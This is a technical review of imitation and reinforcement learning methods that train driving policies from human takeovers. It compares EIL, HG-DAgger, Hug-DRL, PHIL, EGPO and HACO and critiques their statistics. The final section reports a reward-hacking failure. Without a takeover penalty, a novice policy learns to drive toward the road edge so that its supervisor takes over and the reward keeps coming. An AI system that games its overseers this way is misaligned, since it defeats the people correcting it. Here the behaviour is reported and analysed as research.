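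In simulation, the expert was a program with hand-tuned weights for the same quantities. It took over whenever the novice's action scored above a set threshold. EIL learned to drive down a hallway and make a right turn from fewer samples than behavioral cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a middle setting worked best. Taking over too readily kept the novice from making mistakes it could learn from, but the novice also learned almost nothing when the expert rarely took over.

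A human supplied the takeovers on the physical car. The first two columns show how many samples each method needed before the car consistently made the right turn without a collision. The other columns describe the car's driving after 24 rounds. Jerkiness measures how quickly the steering angle changed.

| Driver | Expert samples | All samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
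| Behavioral cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The claim about one minute holds, but HG-DAgger needed even less expert control and half as much driving overall. It also kept slightly farther from obstacles, but EIL's final policy drove more smoothly. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the expert had left alone. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that learning from the periods when the expert did not intervene avoids collisions sooner.

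The human expert had also trained to take over at about the same level of danger every time. In a third experiment, a neural network served as the expert in a car-racing game and often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Later simulator studies that used EIL as a baseline did not always have an expert as consistent as this human.

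### When the driver reacts late

EIL can mark the stretch before a takeover as bad, but it does not show what the novice should have done instead. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues tried to fill in those missing actions in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (2020). Their group's earlier paper, *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018), used a takeover on a small car as the cue to save buffered data for training. The 2020 method also rewrites the saved actions.

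The computer keeps the last M steps in memory. If the expert takes over at time t, the method assumes that the novice's action at t − M was still fine, and interpolates between it and the expert's first action. Suppose M is 4, the novice was steering straight at t − 4, and the expert's first steering command is −0.4. Linear interpolation then gives the three intermediate steps the labels −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The novice learns to begin the correction earlier and more gently than the expert did. Some later work on fleet logs also shifts corrections earlier.

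However, the car never executed those three commands. If it had started turning at t − 3, it would have been in a different position at t − 2 and might have needed less steering there. The interpolation also starts from an action that was already wrong if M is too small, and overwrites good driving if M is too large.

The second correction divides the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a *sub-goal*, a numerical code for where the car should be k steps ahead, and the lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. A late takeover distorts the car's path for a moment, but the car may be back where it should be k steps later. The sub-goal is then correct even though some of the actions leading to it were wrong.

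No one labels the sub-goals. During training, the upper level compares its prediction with the code for the state that the car actually reached k steps later, and with the code for a randomly chosen state. If d₊ and d₋ are the distances to these two codes, the loss is

(exp(d₊) / (exp(d₊) + exp(d₋)))²

which falls as the prediction moves toward the state reached and away from the random one. The random state is necessary because otherwise the network could give every state the same code and have no error.

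Bi and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a town with 80 other vehicles. The expert combined a program that steered along a planned route with a human who took over in difficult situations. Training began with 30 minutes of recorded driving, and each later round added data from a 15-minute test. Interpolation and sub-goals each increased the time and distance the car drove between takeovers. The combination did best and needed the least new data per round. The best value of k was 5, or 1.25 seconds at four frames per second. With smaller values, the upper level hardly looked ahead, and with larger ones, the lower level could not learn to reach the sub-goals.

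The distance between takeovers depends on the expert's patience as well as the car's driving, so an expert who came to trust the novice could also have increased this distance. A fixed test without an expert would have separated the two effects. Bi and colleagues also tested a one-tenth-scale truck among pedestrians, and the amount of new data fell from round to round. That test used interpolation without sub-goals, so it does not show whether the full method works on a physical vehicle.

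### Races with programmed experts

*A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared HG-DAgger and EIL more directly, but with a program as the expert instead of a human. The program used pure pursuit, which steers toward a point farther along a known path. At every step, it compared its command with the novice's and took over when the speeds or steering angles differed by more than a set amount. The novice's only input was lidar scans.

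All training took place in simulation, with 20,000 expert labels per method. On a new simulated track, the EIL novice travelled 15.89 metres before failing, the HG-DAgger novice 12.34, the DAgger novice 8.90 and the behavioral cloning novice 7.84. On a physical one-tenth-scale car, the distances were 38.04 metres for EIL, 37.74 for HG-DAgger, 8.49 for DAgger and 6.44 for behavioral cloning. None of the novices completed a lap in either test.

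These results favour takeovers over DAgger's labelling, but they give little evidence on whether a novice gains anything by also learning from the times when the expert doesn't intervene. On the physical car, EIL and HG-DAgger differed by 30 centimetres, less than 1% of the distance. EIL had one clearer success in simulation, where only its novice learned to finish a lap of the training track when the expert drove at an average of 8.24 metres per second. But when the researchers used the imitation policies as starting points for reinforcement learning, only the one that began with HG-DAgger completed a lap on the physical car.

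*MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that every expert correction is good. Its experts were five versions of a race-winning program that tried to overtake another car, each with a built-in error that made it steer in the opposite direction half the time. MEGA-DAgger cleans HG-DAgger's recordings in two steps.

The first step removes dangerous driving. If h is the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a minimum safe distance, the safety score is

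h(next step) − (1 − γ) · h(this step)

with γ between 0 and 1. The score turns negative when the car approaches an obstacle too quickly for the distance that remains. The drive then ends, and the method deletes the last 70 steps as well, because the mistake probably began before the danger was visible. This is the same reasoning that EIL applies to the novice before a takeover. The second step looks for similar lidar scans with conflicting labels, and gives them all the action that scored best on safety and speed combined.

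The resulting novice collided in 21.2% of test drives and overtook in 78.1%, compared with averages of 34.8% and 64.9% for the five experts. It also beat the best of them. Most of the gain over ordinary HG-DAgger came from removing dangerous stretches. However, the experts' only fault was to reverse the steering at random, which made them easier to outperform because when one was wrong, another would often have a correct answer for the same situation. Human drivers may share the same bad habits, which would leave no good label to choose in the second step. The physical test only showed a small car overtaking a slower one, without collision rates.

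### Does silence mean approval?

A program acting as the expert can be designed so that not taking over always means approval. The pure-pursuit program checked every command and took over as soon as one differed too much from its own. A human may let the car keep driving because it is driving well, because they aren't paying attention, or because they want to see whether it will recover by itself.

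In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested the assumption with human experts in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. To imitate growing trust, they asked the experts to tolerate larger mistakes as the novice improved. This made the delays partly artificial, but the experts also reacted late on their own and sometimes took over when a crash was already unavoidable. For EIL, the researchers counted driving as approved only if it was more than 30 steps before a takeover. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

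| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Learning from Delayed Intervention | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, the EIL novice drove faster than any of the others and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that it had learned to treat mistakes as approved because the expert had not yet reacted to them. At the roundabout and the intersection, however, it did no worse than HG-DAgger. Treating the absence of a takeover as approval can therefore fail completely where experts are slow to react, though it is not always harmful. Researchers could not detect this problem from the takeover data alone.

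Their own method, in the last row, asks the expert to grade how late each takeover was, from 1 (a reaction to a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). It then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover must have a higher cost than one that did not, provided the expert was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. The method therefore treats the absence of a takeover as better evidence of good driving when the expert is strict than when the expert is lenient. When the researchers replaced the experts' grades with the delays the researchers had asked for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%, still well below HG-DAgger's.

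Late takeovers also harm HG-DAgger, even though it does not learn from the periods when the expert leaves the system in control. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot, with a program acting as the expert and training sets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones.

Even when an expert is paying attention, the absence of a takeover doesn't necessarily show that a policy is good. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that many different policies can avoid takeovers equally well. If an expert takes over at any departure from the one best action, only the best policy avoids takeovers. But if the expert takes over only for one dangerous action, a policy can avoid that action and still be useless. In the paper's simulated moon landing, a program stopped the craft whenever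 it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground.

Their remedy starts from a policy that already contains some information about the task, and penalizes both takeovers and departures from that policy. It landed the craft and coped better with delayed takeovers. It barely helped when the starting policy contained no information beyond what the takeovers supplied. All the experts in these experiments were programs. A car could avoid takeovers by staying parked, much as the craft could by staying away from the ground, but Kendall and colleagues had ruled that out in 2018 by making speed the reward.

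## Human guidance of reinforcement learning in driving simulators, 2021–2023

A group led by Chen Lv at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore trained a simulated car on both the moment of each human takeover and the steering that followed. Kendall and colleagues' car had learned only from the moment of takeover. In the group's method, Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning), a person takes the wheel while the car learns by trial and error, and the car copies the person's steering only if it looks worth copying. The group described the method in a preprint, *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), and later in a journal article, *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which added new training figures.

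### Learning from a reward

The novice in Hug-DRL learns from a reward, as Kendall's car did. An actor network drives, and a critic network rates its actions. Learning starts slowly because the novice at first steers randomly, which mostly leads to crashes.

The critic's rating is again Q(s, a), the expected future reward, here with a discount factor of 0.95. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so a crash one second ahead counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

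Hug-DRL builds on TD3, a successor to the algorithm used in Kendall's car. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate actions. It stores every step in a *replay buffer* and trains on samples from it. The critics can learn from any stored step, whoever was driving, so the buffer can easily include steps where a person was steering.

Hug-DRL's reward is a sum of penalties for being close to the road's edge, being close to the vehicle ahead, steering jerkily and crashing. The journal version adds a penalty at the first step of each takeover, but not at later ones, since by then the person is driving.

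HG-DAgger treats every correction as right and learns nothing from steps without one. With a reward function, the novice can also learn from its own driving when nobody intervenes. The reward scores the human's driving too, so the novice can in principle discard a bad correction or end up better than its teacher. However, somebody has to specify what good driving is. Human-AI Copilot Optimization, from the same period, does not use a reward function.

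### How the driver's steering enters training

A participant took control by turning the wheel more than 5 degrees. Control returned to the novice once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds, or four steps. Taken literally, this rule would end a takeover whenever a driver held the wheel steady through a bend.

During a takeover, the human's command replaces the novice's completely, as in HG-DAgger. Training is less absolute. If μ(s) is the steering the actor would choose in state s, its loss on a step that the human drove is

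−Q(s, μ(s)) + ω · (a_human − μ(s))²

The first part of the actor's loss falls when the actor picks actions to which the critic assigns high values. The second part, behavioral cloning, falls when the actor steers like the human. Only the first part applies to steps where the novice is driving.

The second part, the cloning term, is included because an actor improves by small adjustments. Suppose the critic's ratings have a low peak near the novice's current steering, and the critic then learns from a human correction that there is a higher peak on the other side of a dip. An actor that only climbs the ratings would stay on the low peak, so the cloning term pulls it across the dip.

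The weight ω depends on how the critic compares the two actions. For a single human action it is

ω = λᵏ · (max[exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, μ(s))), 1] − 1)

where k is the number of the training episode and λ is slightly below 1. If the critic rates the human's action 0.5 higher than the novice's, the bracket is e^0.5 − 1, or about 0.65. If it rates the human's action equal or lower, the bracket is 0 and the actor does not copy it. The factor λᵏ makes all human steering fade as training goes on. With λ at 0.99, for example, it would be 0.37 after 100 episodes and under 0.01 after 500.

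Fifteen participants tested this on a novice that could already drive. They could correct it for ten episodes, and then it drove twenty more alone, with a mean reward of 0.92 under Hug-DRL, 0.76 under a method that kept the cloning weight fixed, and 0.19 under one that trained only the critic on human actions. The low reward for the critic-only method fits the explanation about peaks. The gap between 0.92 and 0.76 is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.50), so this experiment is weak evidence on whether the adjustable weight helps.

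### The participant study

Forty people aged 21 to 34 took part across all the experiments. They sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors showing CARLA. The novice received a 45-by-80-pixel image in which each pixel's value gave the type of object. It controlled only the steering and had to overtake three slower vehicles on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing. Each episode ended when the car reached the finish line or collided.

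In the main experiment, ten licensed drivers practised for half an hour and then guided three learning methods without knowing which was which. Guidance was intermittent. Participants could intervene in 30 of every 100 episodes, and the monitors were off for the rest. Training lasted 500 episodes. All the learning agents, including the unguided one, started from a network already trained on human examples. Without that start, Hug-DRL's mean episode length was 84.8 steps instead of 93.1.

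The tests used five scenarios that had not appeared in training: an empty road, two urban layouts, a highway without pedestrians, and a road with motorcycles and a bus.

| Method | Use of human actions | Mean steps per training episode | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | Critic, and actor with a changing weight | 93.1 | 100% |
| IA-RL | Critic, and actor with a fixed weight | 83.2 | 65.3% |
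| HI-RL | Critic only | 75.8 | 76.9% |
| Unguided reinforcement learning | None after the initial network | 44.3 | 84.6% |
| DAgger | Labels, no reward | – | 84.6% |
| Behavioral cloning | Labels, no reward | – | 73.1% |

All three guided methods survived longer in training than the unguided method, but two of them did worse than it in the tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that some bad human actions disrupted the training data. If so, human guidance can make a reinforcement learner worse, and its effect depends heavily on how the algorithm handles it.

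The percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 26, so Hug-DRL apparently succeeded in all 26 tests and DAgger in 22. If the two were equally reliable, the chance of all four failures being DAgger's would be 1 in 16. The evidence is much stronger that IA-RL, which failed nine tests, is less reliable than Hug-DRL. Testing from more starting positions would not be enough to show which method is better, because training again with another participant might produce a better or worse novice.

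DAgger also faced some handicaps. This version blended the participant's steering with the novice's during corrections, which neither the original DAgger nor HG-DAgger does, and it stopped after at most 50 episodes, a tenth as many as the reinforcement learners had. According to the preprint's supplement, DAgger's first demonstration and all the demonstrations for behavioral cloning took place in scenario 1, the empty road. The main text describes overtaking, so the scenario number may be a mistake, but if it is correct, behavioral cloning had no examples of the task.

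The training figures changed enough between the preprint and the article to reverse the order of IA-RL and HI-RL on both reward and episode length, but the test success rates are identical. The published tests may have used networks from the earlier training runs, in which case the last two columns of the table describe different novices.

Wu and colleagues also report that Hug-DRL reached IA-RL's final reward in 171 episodes, an efficiency gain of 192.4%. The percentage is 500/171 minus 1, which assumes that IA-RL needed all 500 episodes to reach that reward. If IA-RL had levelled off after 300 episodes, the gain would have been 75%.

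### Watching all the time or some of the time

The same ten people later guided Hug-DRL continuously, with the monitors on throughout. They drove 25.0% of the steps, compared with 14.9% under intermittent guidance. They rated the workload at 3.7 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), compared with 1.9 before. All ten found continuous guidance more tiring.

The novice's mean reward when driving by itself was −0.26 with continuous guidance and −0.42 with intermittent guidance. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), and Wu and colleagues conclude that intermittent guidance is good enough. With only ten participants, however, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from continuous guidance. Practice may also explain some of the difference, because participants had another half-hour on the simulator before the continuous sessions. The comparison does support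 the claim that people can look away for most of the training and still produce a useful novice. In a real car, someone would also have to watch during the other 70 episodes.

### Do the participants need any expertise?

The study claims that participants need no particular proficiency, experience or driving licence. To test this, the researchers recruited ten more people, five with licences and five without, and gave them no practice. Under continuous guidance, the overall mean reward was −0.48 with these participants and −0.21 with the ten practised ones. The article treats the difference as insignificant (p = 0.11).

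This can be checked from the preprint's supplement, which ranks 30 training runs by reward, ten with practised participants, ten with unpractised ones and ten unguided. The published differences in mean rank imply means of 24.4 for practised participants, 16.6 for unpractised ones and 5.5 for no guidance, where 30 is best. A mean of 5.5 is possible only if the unguided runs took the bottom ten places. The practised participant's run therefore had the higher reward in 89 of the 100 possible pairings of a practised participant with an unpractised one. A rank test on these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.003.

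The published value is so much larger because the test measures the gap against the spread of all 30 runs, including the very poor unguided ones, and corrects for making three comparisons. This is a legitimate way to test whether any of three groups differ, but a weak way to show that two of them do not. The published value is also larger for the steps that the novice drove by itself. Practised participants come out ahead in 80 of the 100 pairs, and the p-value falls from 0.28 to about 0.02.

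So skill did matter, but it is less clear which skill, because the practised group had also been through the whole main experiment, and all of them had licences. A separate comparison of people with and without licences found no significant difference, but it had only five people in each group. With groups that small, a rank test finds a significant difference only if one group does better in at least 23 of the 25 pairs, so the result is very weak evidence that having a licence makes no difference.

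The results do support a weaker claim, that guidance from unpractised people was better than none, since all of their runs ranked above all of the unguided ones. Wu and colleagues explain that a reinforcement learner normally explores by making small random changes to its own steering, while even a clumsy person will try larger, more sensible changes. That seems right for this task, where anyone can see which way to steer around a slow vehicle. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the rewards may not have been on the same scale. The preprint lists an extra reward for forward progress in the guided runs of this comparison but none in the main experiment's unguided runs, which may be the ones used in the ranking.

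### Replaying the most useful corrections

Steps driven by a human are a small part of a replay buffer, so random sampling seldom selects them. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed PHIL (prioritized human-in-the-loop), which samples the valuable human steps more often.

Ordinary prioritized replay favours steps that surprised the critic. The surprise, or temporal-difference error, is

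δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the critic's estimate before the step and its revised estimate afterwards. PHIL adds a term for human steps:

priority = |δ| + ε + exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, π(s)))

Here π is the actor's policy, and ε is a tiny constant that ensures every step can be drawn. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to its priority raised to a power between 0 and 1.

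With a power of 1 and a surprise of 0.2, a step driven by the novice has a priority of 0.2. A human step has a priority of 1.2 if the critic rates it the same as the novice's choice and 2.9 if the critic rates it higher by 1, so PHIL replays the higher-rated step almost fifteen times as often as the novice's. A human action rated lower by 2 still has a priority of about 0.34. PHIL therefore replays even a poor correction more often than the novice's own driving, other things being equal, and the actor then copies the correction with a fixed weight, whereas Hug-DRL would have ignored it.

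Sampling by surprise alone made the novice learn faster at first but perform worse in the end than sampling by the critic's comparison alone. Wu and colleagues point out that the critic needs training before its comparisons are reliable. The same problem applies to Hug-DRL, where λᵏ gives human steering the most influence in the early episodes, when the critic is least able to evaluate it.

PHIL was tested on two tasks in CARLA. In the first, the car turned left from a side road into traffic that would not yield. The novice controlled the accelerator and brake, while another program steered along the path. In the second, the car was boxed in by congestion on a highway, and the novice steered while another program controlled its speed. The novice gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision or the start of a takeover.

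The group recorded people on a simulator, trained a program to imitate them, and let the program intervene in these training runs under fixed conditions, with no human taking part. This made the comparison between algorithms fair and repeatable, but it removed the fatigue, hesitation and changing standards that make human takeovers hard to learn from.

In the left turn, PHIL needed fewer than 50 episodes to match the best final reward of any rival, which Wu and colleagues describe as an efficiency gain of over 700%. The training curves cover 400 episodes, and 400/50 is 8, so the calculation again seems to count the entire training period for the rival. If the rival had reached that reward in 200 episodes, the gain would be 300%. In the congestion task, PHIL took 220 episodes to match the best rival's final distance, for a reported gain of 120%. The same calculation with 400 and 220 episodes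 would give 82%, so the reported figure must have some other basis.

After training, each policy drove 50 times in each scenario. The table shows the mean distance in metres before the drive ended. IA-RL and HI-RL were adapted to the new tasks.

| Policy | Left turn | Left turn, varied traffic | Congestion | Congestion, varied traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHIL | 21.28 | 21.29 | 80.15 | 77.29 |
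| IA-RL | 20.37 | 19.46 | 79.26 | 78.39 |
| HI-RL | 20.87 | 19.90 | 76.27 | 73.57 |
| Program imitating the human | 20.70 | 20.90 | 80.11 | 75.15 |

The courses were about 21 and 80 metres long, so most policies came close to the maximum distance, and differences in distance understate differences in failure rate. PHIL went furthest in every scenario except congestion with varied traffic, where IA-RL went slightly further. PHIL also went further than the program that had guided it. This is clearest in the left turn, where PHIL's distance hardly varied between drives but the program's did, presumably because the program sometimes crashed. The reward penalized those crashes, whereas imitation alone would not have taught PHIL to avoid them.

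The trained policies ran on a robotic vehicle's computer, but the traffic was simulated in CARLA. The group later tested guided learning on a ground vehicle.

Wu and colleagues also replaced a third of the program's guidance with random actions, to imitate an incompetent teacher. PHIL's test distances barely changed. But random errors go in all directions, so they partly cancel out, while the people in Schrum and colleagues' study steered consistently too early or too late. A critic would have to assign a low value to that kind of steering to keep the novice from learning it.

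PHIL has performed less well in tests by other researchers. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) used it as a baseline in an emergency-braking task and a left turn. PHIL's mean route completion was 59 in the braking task (standard deviation 23) and 38 in the left turn (standard deviation 32). These tasks differed from the 2021 ones, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Even so, PHIL's almost perfect completion of one left turn in 2021 is poor evidence that it can handle left turns in general.

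## Human-AI Copilot Optimization, 2021–2022

Hug-DRL and PHIL both use a reward function as well as takeovers. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, a method with no reward function. HACO learns from when a human takes over, what the human then does, and the driving the human allows without taking over. It developed from an earlier method that had a reward function and used a program in place of the human.

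### A program as guardian

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled the earlier method, EGPO, on a driving lesson. The instructor is a *guardian* with two parts, an expert and a switch that controls who drives. The expert was a neural network that had already learned to drive in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road maps automatically. The expert reached its destination in 86% of test drives.

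In any situation, this expert assigns each possible action a probability density, which is high for actions it would readily take and low for those it would avoid. At each step, the switch lets the novice drive if the density of the novice's action is at least η, and otherwise the expert drives. With η at 0, the expert never takes over. Performance fell as η rose above 0.05, because the novice had less freedom to explore.

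The novice learned by soft actor-critic, or SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours policies with high rewards and varied actions. It earned reward for moving toward the destination and for arriving. The trouble is that the car makes the same progress whoever is driving, so a novice could collect the expert's rewards by getting the expert to take over. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues set a limit C on the number of steps the guardian should drive per episode. They then trained the novice to maximize

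total reward − λ · (steps driven by the guardian − C)

where λ grows while the guardian drives too much and shrinks when it drives less. The limit was 20 steps in episodes of up to 1,500.

After about 200,000 steps, the novice succeeded in 85% of test drives without the guardian, almost matching the expert. It averaged 0.56 crashes per drive, fewer than the expert's 1.26. When the researchers set the reward to zero, so that the novice learned only from the guardian, it still succeeded in 79% of drives. The novice drove worse when it was trained with weaker experts, which succeeded in only 60% or 30% of drives.

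Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, explain how such a switch can hold a novice back. If the novice tries to overtake a slow vehicle but the expert prefers to follow it, the switch hands control to the expert every time and the car never overtakes. They also prove a limit on how far the mixed driving during training can outperform the expert. That limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99, while no drive can earn more than 100 times the largest reward for one step. The theorem therefore rarely rules anything out, and the overtaking example is the better argument. Their alternative lets the expert step in only when the novice's action is predicted to lower the future reward by more than a set amount.

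### Replacing the program with a person

Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial with a human guardian on a single map. After 15,000 steps and about 6 crashes in training, the novice succeeded in 90% of test drives. SAC with a limit on crashes reached 94%, but only after 185,000 steps and about 450 crashes.

In EGPO, a program gives the switch function a probability density for each action. A person cannot do this ten times a second, so HACO has no switch function. Instead, the human watches and presses a paddle beside the steering wheel to take over. Li and colleagues also dropped the reward, which EGPO had needed less than expected.

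EGPO's guardian checked each action before the car carried it out, so a takeover always coincided with the action that caused it. In HACO, a person takes over instead and reacts late, when the novice may already be doing something else. HACO's method of penalizing takeovers is meant to handle this delay.

### Learning values without a reward

HACO's novice keeps proposing an action a_n while the human drives, so every step of a takeover records two actions for the same situation, the novice's and the human's a_h. The novice's policy π is trained to maximize

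Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

where Q is a *proxy value* that stands in for the missing reward, H is the policy's entropy, and Q_int is the expected future cost of takeovers.

A neural network learns the proxy value by minimizing, over the steps that the human drove,

Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

If the network assigns a value of 0.4 to the novice's action and 0.1 to the human's, the difference is 0.3, and training lowers the novice's value and raises the human's. Expert Intervention Learning ranks actions in a similar way.

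HACO also takes later consequences into account by adding another term to the loss, the squared gap between Q(s, â) and the target

y = γ · (Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′))

Here â is the action the car carried out, s′ is the next state, a′ is the novice's choice there, and α sets the weight of the entropy. Kendall and colleagues' critic had a similar target, but it began with a reward term. Ignoring entropy, with γ at 0.99, a state that leads to a proxy value of 1 ten steps later has a value of about 0.90. Corrections therefore affect the values of the preceding driving data, which HG-DAgger would have discarded.

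The two terms interact in a way that turns out to matter. On a step where the human's action differs from the novice's, the part of the printed loss that depends on the human's action is

(y − Q(s, a_h))² − Q(s, a_h)

which is smallest when Q(s, a_h) = y + ½. A step of human driving therefore works like a reward of ½, even though HACO has no reward function.

The entropy term keeps the novice's actions varied. A policy that chooses among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that always chooses the same action has an entropy of 0. Li and colleagues included this term because the proxy value can spread only through states that the car visits, and a novice that began repeating the same behavior early in training would seldom reach the states that the human prefers. The exploration is safer than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the human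 can interrupt it.

### The cost of a takeover

HACO charges the novice at the first step of each takeover and at no other time. The charge is

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors of steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

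Suppose the novice is driving straight and accelerating, with the action (0, 0.8), when another car pulls out. The human takes over, steers left and brakes, with the action (−0.6, −0.8). The dot product a_n · a_h is −0.64 and the lengths are 0.8 and 1, so the cosine is −0.8 and the penalty, one minus the cosine, is 1.8. If the human had steered left but kept accelerating, with the action (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine would have been 0.8 and the penalty 0.2.

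A separate network learns Q_int, the expected discounted sum of future charges. At ten steps per second, a charge of 1.8 one second ahead adds about 1.63 to the current Q_int. The novice can therefore learn to avoid both the action at the moment of a takeover and the driving that leads up to it.

The cosine-based penalty makes late takeovers less harmful. If the novice drifts toward the edge of the road and has just begun to steer back when the human takes over, both are steering the same way, so the penalty is close to 0. A fixed penalty would have punished the novice for correcting itself.

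However, the cosine ignores how strong the actions are. If the novice touches the brake when the human would brake as hard as possible, the takeover cost is zero, because both action vectors point in the same direction. The proxy value can still rank the harder braking higher, but the takeover cost does not contribute to that ranking. The takeover cost also applies only at the first step, so it is the same for a takeover of one second as for one of twenty, other things being equal. HACO therefore penalizes the frequency of takeovers more directly than the share of time that the human has to drive.

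### Results in MetaDrive and CARLA

Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 MetaDrive maps and tested it on 50 others, with traffic, cones and warning triangles on the roads. The novice received its own speed and heading, directions to the destination, and 240 distance readings like those from a lidar scanner. Each collision added 1 to the simulator's *safety cost*. The table compares HACO with some of the other methods the team tested. Intervention weighted regression (IWR) resembles HG-DAgger but gives the human's corrections extra weight in training.

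| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SAC with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SAC with a crash limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| Behavioral cloning | 36,000 | – | 1.00 | 0.01 |
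| Human | – | – | 0.16 | 0.98 |

HACO trained for about 50 minutes. The human drove 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or about 14 minutes in total, and the takeover rate fell as the novice improved. At the same speed, a million steps of SAC would take 28 hours. HACO began without recorded human driving, while HG-DAgger and IWR each needed 30,000 steps of it before their interactive training, because they did not learn even basic driving from smaller recordings.

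SAC had 92 times as many crashes as HACO, but it drove for 33 times as many steps. Per 1,000 steps, SAC crashed 2.8 times and HACO once. The gap was probably wider early in training, because SAC's average includes its later, more competent driving. Total crashes are also a reasonable comparison if the question is how many crashes it takes to train a policy. But even with a person watching and ready to take over, HACO's car crashed about once every 100 seconds, which is far too often for training in a real car.

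HACO's finished policy was also less safe than its success rate suggests. A drive counts as a success if the car reaches its destination, and crashes evidently do not end the drive, because IWR's car averaged more than three per drive. HACO's car crashed about five times as often as the human and about as often as SAC's. The benefit of human help was that the policy needed little training.

For the CARLA test, Li and colleagues trained HACO in one simulated town and tested it in another. The novice saw a top-down picture of the road with each type of object marked. After 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, it succeeded in 35% of test drives. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had the same success rate after 500,000 steps. HACO's safety cost in testing was 11.84, compared with 80.84 for PPO.

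This shows that HACO can learn from both images and distance readings, but the result is modest because both policies failed in almost two thirds of the drives. PPO was also a weak baseline. In MetaDrive, PPO with a crash penalty had reached a success rate of only 0.69 after more than 24,000 crashes, and SAC had succeeded more often with fewer crashes. The safety cost may rise at every step while a car scrapes along an obstacle, so 80.84 is hard to read as 80 separate accidents. If it does, the gap reflects how long contact lasted more than how often it happened.

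### A novice that exploits its supervisor

If the novice isn't penalized for takeovers, it can learn to cause them. Peng and colleagues showed this by removing the penalty that EGPO applies when the guardian drives. The novice learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, and its success rate was zero in all five training runs.

The novice can learn to head for the edge of the road through ordinary reward-seeking. When it does so, the guardian takes over and drives on, and the reward keeps coming. The critic learns to predict about as much future reward for heading for the edge as for driving well, which takes much more skill. Once the guardian is gone, the same policy leaves the road. The novice only has to learn which actions come before high rewards. It does not need to represent the guardian, although Peng and colleagues write that it "deceives" the guardian.

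HACO without a takeover cost failed in the same way. Its car drove toward the boundary and never completed a test drive. HACO had no reward to collect, but the extra ½ at each step of human driving can act like one. Uninterrupted driving adds nothing of its own to the proxy value, so the novice can raise that value by going where the human will take over. In the group's released code, decisionforce's *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, leaving the road ends the episode, so a car with this habit fails its drive when nobody is there to intervene.

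The problem also appears when the reward for human driving is explicit. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried giving the novice a reward of 1 for every step the human drove. The novice kept misbehaving because that kept the human in control, and it learned nothing useful no matter how much help it received.

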